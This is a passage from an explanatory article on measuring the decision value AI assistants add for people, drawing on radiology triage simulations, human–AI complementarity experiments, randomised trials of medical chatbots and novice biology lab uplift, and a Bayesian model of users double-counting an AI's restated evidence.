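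| Rewards | Probability at which to treat | Average correlation between added information and decision value | Pairs with any decision value | Strongest disagreements with no decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| Five times higher for treating a sick patient | 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| Five times higher for clearing a healthy one | 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

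The last column covers the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most. At a threshold of 5/6, the model rarely gave a probability high enough for a radiologist's opinion to change the decision.

How much a radiologist's review helps depends on which cases are reviewed. With equal rewards and enough time to review 10% of cases, choosing those with the highest expected boundary regret raised the share of correct decisions by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing those closest to the threshold raised it by 7.4 points. Choosing those where the radiologist would probably add the most information raised it by only 4.6 points, little more than the 3.9 points from choosing at random. With a threshold of 1/6, the first two methods were nearly equal, and with 5/6 no method helped much. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit by reviewing cases near the threshold, without modelling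 its radiologists.

The gains are large partly because the model was weak. With equal rewards, reviewing a random half of the cases added 20 points. Reviewing all of them would add about 40, so the model alone can't have been right much more than 60% of the time. Boundary regret depends on accurate probabilities. In one simulation, when the model's log-odds were shifted by 1, the method detected decision value in about half of the cases that had none.

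A more basic limitation is that the method assumes a fixed list of actions and rewards. A buyer who learns that a delivery is certain to be late might renegotiate the contract, which isn't an option in the cost-loss table. Information with no value for the current decision may still be useful if it suggests a new action.

### People leave information unused

Decision value is an upper limit on what a user can gain. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined how much of that potential gain people achieve. They define the value of an AI's prediction as the payoff from the best use of the prediction and the person's judgment together, minus the payoff from the best use of the judgment alone.

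In a reanalysis of an experiment where 5,524 people tried to spot deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions.

In one experiment, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first also used two features whose labels and values the researchers had disguised for participants. If participants had used the models as well as possible, the first could have reduced the error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best achievable from their own guesses alone, and the second by 2.0 points.

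Participants' errors fell by 6.2 points with the first model and 6.0 with the second, so the model that added more information helped only slightly more. Both reductions exceed the models' added information because participants started from their raw guesses, which could have been corrected using past results without any AI. Some of the improvement may also have come from having a second attempt. The second model seems to have helped mainly by correcting people, which a test of added information would not count.

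### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Randomised trials can measure whether people are better off with an assistant than with the sources they would otherwise use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

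Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

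In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often left that condition out of their own answers. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

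An encompassing test that gave the models the full descriptions would have missed these failures, because it measures only what someone could learn from an output. The trial's results also depend on what people ask, what they notice and whom they believe. Replacing the participants with simulated patients did not solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

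The trial used models from 2024, and Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound. A newer model can't improve much on 94.9%, but it may ask better questions and give clearer advice, where the models in these conversations fell short. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model's knowledge may not reach its users, but weak evidence of how often this happens with current products.

### Laboratory work and other trials

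In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet-only group had completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference.

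So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that written answers were a poor substitute for watching someone do the work.

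One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people may have become better at using AI models. The trial can't show how much help a late-2026 model would give.

Models have helped more when the whole task was on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% in the control group. Medical students may also be better than the general public at describing a case and judging the answer.

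*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either a simple chatbot or one of two versions of an agent designed to prepare them for a medical appointment. People who used the agent were more likely to say they felt prepared than those who used the chatbot. This is evidence for the agent's design, but because the control group also had an AI product, the trial doesn't show whether either product is better than a search engine or a list of questions on paper.

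### The case for reframing

An intermediary that adds no information to its source can still save users time. Suppose the recalibrated B's forecasts are buried in a 400-page report. The forecasts are worth $10 per delivery to the user with the $60 backup, but finding each one takes $15 worth of time, so the user ignores the report. An assistant that finds each forecast for $1 is worth $9 per delivery to this user, although it adds zero nats of information beyond the report.

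Correcting a source can be worth even more than the information it adds. The same user spends $70 per delivery when taking the raw B at face value and $50 when using the recalibrated B. Recalibration adds no information, but it saves this user $20 per delivery, twice what B's information is worth when the user already has the market price.

Translation and plain language can help people use sources they otherwise couldn't. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, describes studies of chatbots that turn pathology reports and heart scans into language patients can follow. Most of these studies measured readability or short-term comprehension, so they don't establish that patients' health improved. Chatbots generally gave more accurate and complete answers in English than in Chinese, so the benefits may be smaller for some of the people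 who most need a translation.

According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), conversational tools also remove some of the effort and social pressure that keep people from asking health questions. But it warns that a system that can draw on many sources may not put the reliable ones first.

### When one source looks like two

Fluent restatement has a cost if readers mistake it for a second opinion. Suppose a reader who thinks an event is as likely as not sees a well-calibrated market price of 0.7. An assistant then explains in three confident paragraphs why the chance is about 70%, but its only evidence is the same price. The reader should stay at 0.7. A reader who treats the two as independent evidence multiplies the odds:

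7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which is a probability of 0.84

A second restatement would raise the reader's estimate to 0.93, although the event still happens only 70% of the time. At an estimate of 0.84, the reader's expected Brier score is 0.23, which is worse than the 0.21 expected at 0.70. At 0.84, the reader would also spend $80 on a backup to avoid an expected loss of $70.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, extend this to an AI that shares only part of its evidence with the user. In their model, the user is estimating a number and treats the AI's evidence as entirely separate. Let h be the strength of the user's evidence, a that of the AI's, and k that of what was known beforehand, all measured as precision, or one divided by the variance. If λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has, the user's expected squared error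 is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = k + h + a

If all three strengths are 1, the user's error without the AI is 0.50. With an AI that only repeats the user's evidence (λ = 1), the error rises to 0.56, while the user believes it has fallen to 0.33.

Even an AI with new information can make its user less accurate. If 80% of its evidence overlaps with the user's, ideal use would lower the user's error to 0.47, but double-counting the shared evidence raises it to 0.51. In this example, the AI helps only if the overlap is below 75%. In the model, people ignore the overlap completely. Real users may allow for some of it, especially if the AI names its sources.

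A product could reduce double-counting by showing the source's forecast and its own revision separately, for example "market 70%, revised down 5 points because of this morning's announcement". A pure relay would show a revision of zero. The house-price experiment somewhat supports this approach. Guo and colleagues highlighted the features that gave the first AI model information that participants tended to lack. With the highlights, participants' errors fell by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when they saw only a standard explanation of the model's prediction.
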